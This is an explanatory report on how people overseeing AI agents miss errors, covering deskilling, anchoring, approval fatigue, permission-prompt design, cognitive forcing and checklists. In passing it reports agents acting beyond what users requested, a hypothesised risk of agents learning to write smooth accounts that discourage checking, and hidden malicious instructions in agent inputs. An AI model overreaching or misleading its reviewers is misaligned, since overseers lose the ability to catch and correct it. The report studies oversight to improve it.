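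Even if the doctors did get worse, the study measured how well they worked alone, whereas an overseer has to notice the AI's mistakes. These two skills probably overlap a lot in colonoscopy, where the doctor has to see growths the AI missed. They may overlap less in refunds, where Clara can look up the policy.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in software, though it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. Fifty-two mostly junior programmers worked with a code library that was new to them, about half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI users hadn't finished the task significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is much of what a reviewer of an agent's code has to do. The quiz came straight after one short task,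 so it can't show how long the difference lasts, but the result is a reason to worry about new staff who review work they have never learned to do.

Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence includes users' reports of their own declining attention, and early findings of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures how many errors a reviewer catches. They also suggest that a decline could lead to further decline. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write smooth accounts that discourage checking. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and haven't shown that it happens.

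### Practice, rotation and specialist reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand. They also propose rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, and choosing reviewers for their expertise. They draw these ideas from research on automation and attention, and call for studies to evaluate them. None of the studies described here has tested whether any of the three helps people who oversee AI agents catch more problems.

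Practice without AI has the best indirect support. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The study was small and didn't test a training programme, but its results suggest that Clara should practise on whole cases, from the customer's first message to the decision, because practising only the final step would leave out most of the judgement.

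Rotation can give people the same practice and a rest from reviewing. It also spreads knowledge of the work, so the shop doesn't depend on one person. But a reviewer who has just moved to a new task knows less about it and may do her worst reviewing in the first weeks. The shop can avoid most of this problem by rotating Clara between refunds with the agent and refunds without it, rather than moving her to supplier disputes.

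Using specialist reviewers helps more when reviewers lack the authority to refuse work than when they are losing their skills. A separate team can report to someone who doesn't benefit from approvals, and it can learn which errors an agent tends to make. But people who only review get the least practice at doing the task, so they need that practice more than anyone else. They may also be hard to recruit once nobody in the organisation does the original job.

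The shop could start by having its reviewers decide 50 of the 5,000 monthly refund requests themselves. At ten minutes each, this would take about eight hours a month. The agent could decide the same requests separately, and the reviewers would see its answers only after recording their own. Where the two disagreed, someone else could work out who was right before the shop issued a refund. The reviewers would get practice and feedback, and the shop would learn whether they were still good enough to judge the agent's work.

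## Why reviewers approve work they should reject

A reviewer who knows the task, has enough time and is free to refuse may still approve bad work. Suppose Clara approves a $900 refund even though the order page shows why the shop's policy forbids it. She may see so few bad refunds that she no longer expects one, or she may have started from the agent's recommendation instead of forming her own view. She may have skipped the order page because checking it takes a minute and approving takes a second. A well-written explanation may have made the agent seem competent, or she may have been tired by her ninetieth request of the day.

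All of these end in the same click, so Clara's record of approvals can't show which one was to blame. An experiment can separate them by giving reviewers the same bad refund and changing one thing about the situation:

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare | The share of other refunds that are bad | More misses when the share is lower |
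| The AI's answer anchors her judgement | Whether she decides before or after seeing it | More misses when she sees it first |
| Checking takes more effort than accepting | The number of pages she has to open | More misses when there are more pages |
| Fluent output looks competent | The style and apparent evidence of the explanation | More misses when it is polished |
| Repeated requests wear attention down | The number of earlier requests | More misses later on |

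Few experiments are this tidy. Most show that people miss errors much more clearly than they show why.

### When errors are rare

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyse an experiment in which 57 students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. The researchers had told them the proportion before each block of pictures, so the students knew how rare the cancerous cells were.

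Misses and false alarms moved in opposite directions, so the students had probably become less willing to call a cell cancerous, and not just less attentive. This is sensible up to a point, because if one cell in ten is cancerous, "healthy" is the better guess for an ambiguous picture. A student who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should answer "cancerous" only if the cell's appearance is at least nine times as likely in a cancerous cell as in a healthy one. But that rule is a bad one when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does with cancer or a deleted database.

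A majority vote of seven students missed more of the rare cancerous cells than one student did, because the average student was wrong about more than half of them. An organisation that wants several people to check work for rare errors should therefore let any one of them reject an item, although they will also reject more good work.

### When the AI answers first

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and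 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists may have anchored on the suggestions, or they may have deliberately deferred to a product that had been right the first ten times.

To isolate anchoring, researchers have to vary whether reviewers see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors received the AI's opinion first and others received it as a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. But average accuracy also includes cases where the AI was right, and the effect of anchoring would appear in the cases where it was wrong.

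A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the recommendations in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave these doctors an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the flawed advice and 90.5% without it, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

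Those scores average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the doctors with flawed advice were still right in about 62% of the altered ones. Some of them never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice made doctors worse than they would have been alone or only deprived them of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI, and incorrect AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

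Doctors may copy AI less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell them apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong. In a study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They did about equally badly with false statements and omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which cites the study.

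### When checking is hard or the evidence looks good

People defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Agents' requests can be very hard to verify. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, and reading the prompt carefully doesn't reveal what that is. The user would have to open the script to find out, and few people will do that for every request.

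An answer can also come with evidence that makes further checking seem unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined how 46 doctors responded to AI answers with citations. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each question, they saw an AI system's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

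The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the passages supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease without containing anything that answers the question, and the doctors didn't reliably notice the difference.

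The samples are small, and doctors rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer. The influence may therefore partly have run the other way, with doctors who were already persuaded by the answer reading the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers pair correct and incorrect answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic.

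### Repeated requests and the test of 1,053 people

Users of agents often admit that they don't read permission prompts. Only three of the 16 users asked in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read the prompts carefully, while 13 clicked "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found in interviews with software practitioners that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

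The largest test of what people actually approve is Anthropic's, which placed a dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

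The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have refused about 16 if human and automated misses had been independent. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

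Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been different from the start, for instance by working fast and clicking through everything. A rest halfway through could help separate these explanations, because it should restore a tired reviewer's attention without changing what the reviewer has learned to expect.

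With this many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. It is less certain how well the figure applies to other people. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than a developer whose database is at risk. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful, or it could have made them concentrate on the coding, which they thought was the point of the study.

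Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the results to explain why it was making that reviewer the default. Its announcement didn't list the planted commands or report how often the testers refused safe ones. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, the kind auto mode is built to recognise, so it may catch less than 89% of subtler ones. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let 11% of the commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about protection against malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

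Anthropic also has some evidence from people's own work. It had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work, but it suggests that people also approve harmful actions when the files are their own.

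### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A more accurate AI gives people less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either follow the AI or study the application, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. If the burden of that effort is a tenth of the value of a right answer, studying an application is worthwhile only when the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong about it. Suppose the AI's chance of being right about a candidate rises from 85% to 92%. The recruiter stops studying the application, and the chance of a right decision falls from 100% to 92%. The employer is worse off, but the recruiter is slightly better off because the effort saved outweighs the added risk of a wrong decision.

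To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged whether 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to deserve an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that they knew was right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback. The results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

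| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

(For the groups with AI, the first two rows add the estimated effect of the AI to the average without it.)

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they may have spent the extra time thinking rather than gathering information.

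The difference of one percentage point in accuracy could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a second measure, which gave more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones, but that result was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). Popular accounts make the findings sound much firmer. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results clear and striking. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book by Ethan Mollick as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than those with none, although in the table they did slightly better.

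Collins also points out that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions said one AI had performed "very well" and the other only "well". This wording may have affected the recruiters more than the accuracy did. His main objection is that, judged by accuracy, recruiters relied too little on the 85% AI. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations, but they were right 74% of the time because they overrode more good recommendations than bad ones.

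### When people caught most of the errors

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found much better reviewing among 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks permission to send it. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

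The researchers assigned 20 volunteers to each of four displays:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

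The volunteers with the last display were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, not just more suspicious. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for those who saw only a short description.

The last two displays contained the same facts, so comparing them helps show whether effort matters. Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when the display connected the facts for them, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more). Most of the improvement came from giving people information that the ordinary prompt left out.

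Better displays can't fully explain why these volunteers did better than Anthropic's testers, since even those with the short description refused 45% of the unsafe requests. The volunteers' only job was reviewing, they made just 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The studies also used different people and different requests, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

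One study gives some reason to doubt that showing reviewers fewer prompts is enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another 44 had an automated reviewer that approved eight harmless actions, so they saw only ten prompts, including all seven bad ones, and blocked 53.9% of the bad ones. Participants therefore caught no more bad requests when they had fewer prompts to review and a larger share of them were bad, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone in the first place.

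Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 27 refused to let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only four stopped it from calling the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it.

### Is it rational to approve without checking?

By the cost test, approving everything can be the best policy when errors are rare and checks are slow. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how rare the errors have to be. Let q be the AI's error rate and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it gets through. At the start of a check, the reviewer finds errors at a rate of q/κ per minute, and each one saves c − R minutes. Checking is worth starting only if it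 saves more than a minute per minute spent:

q × (c − R) / κ > 1, or q > κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. If an agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, a reviewer with these parameters should approve its work without reading it. The errors that get through still count as over-reliance, but an unbiased reviewer would let them through too.

How well the policy works depends on how accurately the reviewer estimates q. In the same example, suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer thinks it is wrong 1% of the time. She saves about 12 minutes of her own time per task, but the extra errors make the total loss 33.5 minutes. If she had overestimated the error rate tenfold instead, the loss would have been only about 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure how reliable the AI is should therefore lean towards checking.

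Accuracy figures alone can make sensible deference look like bias. In 219 decisions in the study by Chanda and colleagues, either the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The AI was right in 171 of these (78%), including 84% of those where a citation seemed to support it and 67% of those where none did. The doctors' final answers were right in only 141, so, like the recruiters with the 85% AI, they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. This comparison counts every error equally, which is reasonable for exam questions but not for an agent that might delete a company's records.

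Lijo notes that the experiment with management consultants has the same ambiguity. The consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong advice may have trusted it too much, or they may have seen little point in checking when so little was at stake. Researchers could test for excessive trust by telling participants the AI's true error rate, since people who trust it too much should check more once they know how often it is wrong. They could also vary the stakes, because people who skip checks for good reasons should check more when errors matter more. If neither affects how much people check, habit or fatigue is a better explanation.

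Lijo tested part of this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told the model that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This shows that underestimating the error rate can make a reviewer that follows its instructions about costs check too little, but people may respond less consistently.

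The cost of checking is a weak excuse for approving an obviously dangerous command. If a $60-an-hour developer takes five seconds to read a prompt, the reading costs about 8 cents. Even if only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the developer catches 80% of those, reading every prompt pays once a dangerous command would cost more than about $100. But Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose, so approving without reading may have been rational for them. Repeating the study with a large bonus for stopping a dangerous command would help to settle whether incentives were the problem. If the catch rate rose from 14% to 60%, that would mean most testers could spot the danger but had lacked a reason to look. If it stayed near 14%, paying reviewers to be careful would do little good.

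## Arranging a review so that errors are caught

A bonus may make a reviewer more careful, but arranging the review better can make errors easier to find. Suppose the online shop wants to sell abroad and has an agent write a report on refund rules in other countries. The report makes forty claims, each with a link to a source, and four of the claims are wrong. Clara has to decide which claims the shop can rely on. If she reads from start to finish and opens a link only when something looks odd, she will miss every wrong claim that looks normal.

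### Evidence beside each claim

An obvious improvement is to put the relevant source passages next to each claim. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this on 162 members of the US public, who checked 15 AI-generated answers about three popular science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group received the full articles, another received the three passages that best matched each answer, and another received an AI's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't right.

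The groups judged 81% to 86% of the answers correctly, and the differences could be chance. But they made different mistakes. With H for the catch rate and A for the share of right answers accepted:

accuracy = 0.7A + 0.3H

acceptance = 0.7A + 0.3(1 − H)

Subtracting acceptance from accuracy and solving for H, the share of wrong answers caught, gives H = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. People with the passages were 83.1% accurate and accepted 64.7% of the answers, so they caught about 81% of the wrong ones. The table applies each group's approximate rates to Clara's report.

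| | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Clara's 4 wrong claims: caught | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Clara's 36 right claims: rejected | 3.3 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Time for 40 claims | 31 minutes | 22 minutes | 17 minutes |

All three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a sensitivity (d′) between 1.8 and 2.0. They differed mainly in how readily they rejected an answer. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious raises the catch rate and the false-alarm rate together, so anyone testing a remedy has to report both.

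The false rejections also take time. Reading the passages instead of the full articles would save Clara about nine minutes, but if she spent five minutes rechecking each correct claim she had rejected, the extra rejections would add about twelve. The passages are still worth using if they help her catch more errors, because a wrong refund rule could cost the shop far more than three minutes of her time is worth.

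Clara would probably catch fewer errors than the table suggests, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. But she might be more careful than participants who had no use for the answers. The passages worked best for simple facts. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, though their lead over the passage group could be due to chance. If a claim sums up a whole law, Clara should open the law itself.

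Giving reviewers only a link to a source may do little to help them catch errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) notes that links can reduce over-reliance if people open them, but can increase it if people treat them as a sign of credibility. It cites a study in which people rarely clicked on them. Including the evidence in the answer itself, for example under a dropdown button, may help. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser et al., 2026) cites research in which people engaged more with sources presented this way.

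Rejecting a claim should also be as easy as accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its errors when doing so took extra effort. If Clara can accept a claim with one click, she should be able to reject it with one click and add her reasons later.

### Explanations that people can check

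The AI explanations did the most harm in the study by Irons and colleagues. The researchers asked a model to justify each answer, and it usually did so even when the answer was wrong. Participants given these explanations rated their trust in the AI that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those given the full articles.

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people accept more of an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, without making the person and the AI perform better together than either did alone (summarised in *Is That Clear?*, 2026). But in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check (cited in *AI Watchdog*, 2026).

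More recent experiments fit the second result. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correct spelling and grammar. A full explanation reduced over-reliance the most. A partial one, meant to make people work out the rest themselves, reduced it less, but was still better than none. In tasks like these, people can check an explanation on the spot, for example by adding up the lengths along a path.

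If the agent explains why it thinks a refund rule applies, Clara still has to go back to the source to check the explanation, so the shop should ask the agent for the exact sentence it relied on and where to find it. If Clara also wants the agent's reasoning, Irons and colleagues suggest asking for a case for and against the claim. This has shown promise in fact-checking, though it may not eliminate over-reliance.

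### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Clara could instead read the source, write down what it says about refunds, and only then look at the agent's claim. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately, while others had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it.

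| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI gave wrong advice, and the three forcing designs did about equally well. But across all questions, whether the advice was right or wrong, participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, although a difference of that size may be due to chance.

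Later results are mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before they saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then changed their minds about whether the share was above 25%, correcting 29 wrong judgements and abandoning 38 right ones. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing may have made automation bias worse in some research.

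A milder approach is to ask reviewers questions about the agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. One group identified the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

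People who answered the questions about assumptions over-relied less than those who answered the what-if questions, but not significantly less than people who got no questions. The paper's abstract nonetheless credits the questions about assumptions with reducing over-reliance. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people asked about assumptions as for people who got no questions. Because the two analyses conflict, the study is a weak reason to add such questions.

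If judging first adds a minute per claim, the whole report would take Clara another 40 minutes. She could judge first on only the five claims that would harm the shop most if they were wrong. When the agent's claim changes her mind, she should note which sentence in the source persuaded her, since the medical experts' first opinions didn't protect them from bad advice.

### Stated uncertainty

The agent could also mark the claims it is unsure of. Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels, percentages and information about sources on 5,151 people. These slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought an answer was, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers people would have accepted.

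The researchers also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. An organisation that displays a percentage should therefore say exactly what the percentage measures.

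Uncertainty marks can also make people too suspicious. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers. As with the passages, the benefit depends on how much harm comes from accepting a wrong answer and from rejecting a correct one.

The marks could still help Clara decide where to spend her time. If the agent marks ten claims and three of the four errors are among them, she should start with those ten. If it marks ten claims at random, they will contain one error on average, and the other thirty will look safer than they are. The shop can find out how well the marks identify errors by checking them against the sources in old reports.

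### Smaller pieces of work

Suppose the agent writes that customers in France and Germany can return any item within 14 days for free. That sentence makes claims about two countries, the kinds of item, the deadline and the cost. Clara may find the 14 days in the source and accept the rest without checking it. Splitting the sentence would give her more claims to check, but each would be easier. Irons and colleagues found that people were less accurate on lists and summaries than on single facts, though they didn't test whether splitting an answer helps.

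Some direct evidence supports breaking up an agent's work. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people could steer and check data analysis better when the software split it into parts they could edit. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used an agent whose individual actions they could inspect and change. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session, versus 1.75 with an ordinary agent, but their success rates were about the same (53% and 50%).

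A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's steps. People who checked a long log missed small but important errors. A display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel surer of their judgement, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

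How reviewers check the pieces of an agent's work may matter more than how the software displays them. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) recorded how people checked an agent's work. Those who looked only at the output judged it successfully in 1 of 10 cases. Those who also looked at the agent's workflow succeeded in 4 of 8, and those who compared different sources or reran a step succeeded in 17 of 23. In one task, the agent had accepted a fictional place on a CV as a real European location, an error that people could find only by checking the place itself. Participants chose their own methods, so cross-checking may have succeeded more often because more careful people chose it.

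### A checklist for known errors

Clara's checklist should reflect the mistakes that agents make with sources. Chanda and colleagues found that doctors were often persuaded by a passage on the right topic that didn't support the answer, and reviewers in other studies missed omissions as well as false statements. For each claim, Clara could ask:

- Does the passage state this, or does it only discuss the same subject?
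- Do the number, date and country match?
- Does the source give an exception that the claim leaves out?
- Is the rule still in force?

At ten seconds per question, going through the list for forty claims would take about 27 minutes, which is longer than reading the passages takes. The shop could save some of that time by having software compare numbers and dates.

The evidence for checklists is thin. In three experiments with medical tasks, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that warning people about an AI's biases and errors could reduce how much they adopted those biases. This gives some support to telling reviewers what to look for. General reminders to think carefully look less promising. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*) gave doctors such a reminder in a randomised trial and found no improvement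 in their diagnoses, although doctors they interviewed liked it.

A list can also draw attention away from errors that aren't on it. Clara should therefore note any others she finds, and the shop should drop questions that never reveal an error.

### A second reviewer

Suppose Clara and a colleague each catch 81% of wrong claims and reject 16% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. A second review could help a lot, depending on how they handle disagreements. If either of them can reject a claim, they will stop 96% of the wrong claims, but also 29% of the right ones, or ten or eleven of the 36 right claims. If both have to reject it, they will stop only 66% of the wrong claims and about 3% of the right ones. They could also have a third person settle their disagreements, which would involve about eleven claims. Each arrangement adds at least 22 minutes of work.

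The two reviewers' mistakes won't be fully independent. Suppose one of the four errors comes from a government page that describes an old law. The page supports the claim, so both reviewers will probably accept it. Clara's colleague would be more likely to find the error by looking up the current rule without seeing the agent's claim or its source.

In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two members of staff reviewed an agent's summaries of ten researchers' work without seeing each other's ratings. A workbook showed them each finding, its source and the agent's reasoning, and left out details that wouldn't help them judge. The study counted a finding as usable only if both reviewers accepted or edited it. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many more errors two reviewers caught than one would have.

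### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which this social accountability reduced automation bias. That research predates language models, but applying it takes little effort. For example, a colleague could tell Clara in advance that she will be asked about three of the forty claims, chosen at random.

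*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs than in studies of online workers with no stake in the result. It suggests that people without an incentive may not review the AI's advice properly. The experts also knew more, so motivation may not explain the whole difference. The difference is still a reason to expect that some remedies tested on online workers will have smaller effects on professionals.

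Clara should answer both for wrong claims she accepts and for needless delays. If her manager asks only about wrong claims, she can protect herself by rejecting anything doubtful, and if he or she asks only about delays, by accepting everything. It would be unfair to hold Clara responsible for an error she had no time or information to find.

### Remedies that people like and dislike

People's ratings are a poor guide to which of these remedies work. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people given the AI explanations caught far fewer errors than people given the full articles, yet rated their material more useful. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, participants who answered both sets of questions gave the highest ratings for helpfulness, but they didn't over-rely significantly less than the other groups.

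Effective remedies can be unpopular. Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues found the AI more complex to use with forcing than without it. They were also slightly less keen to use it often, but that difference could be due to chance. Across the designs, people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. *Is That Clear?* also notes that aids to deliberation can reduce over-reliance and still get worse ratings.

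People's dislike of a check matters if they can skip it. People easily ignore optional checks such as source links, and hour-long experiments can't show whether anyone would keep writing down a first judgement for months. The shop should require the unpopular checks only for a few important claims, and then see whether Clara still does them.

### What Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose

Mitchell and colleagues combine many of these ideas in a list of measures for agent developers and organisations that use agents. Their position paper includes no trial of its own.

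| Group | What they propose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Have people judge first, choose when to see the AI's answer, answer questions about their reasoning, and verify consequential steps | Forcing reduced over-reliance in 2021, but later trials are mixed |
| Design of decisions | Limit what needs approval, group related changes, let software check what needs no judgement, and add a second person for important actions | Some displays help people find problems, but without a clear gain in accuracy. Little direct evidence on second reviewers |
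| Monitoring | Track review times, overrides and requests for evidence, plant known errors, and compare agents' summaries with their logs | Mostly proposals for measuring oversight, not tested ways of improving it |
| Training | Practise without AI, learn what errors to expect, and learn to notice fading attention | Warnings about AI errors helped in one set of experiments. The rest is indirect |
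| Workload | Require breaks, rotate people and share long tasks between shifts | Indirect, from research on fatigue and other automation |
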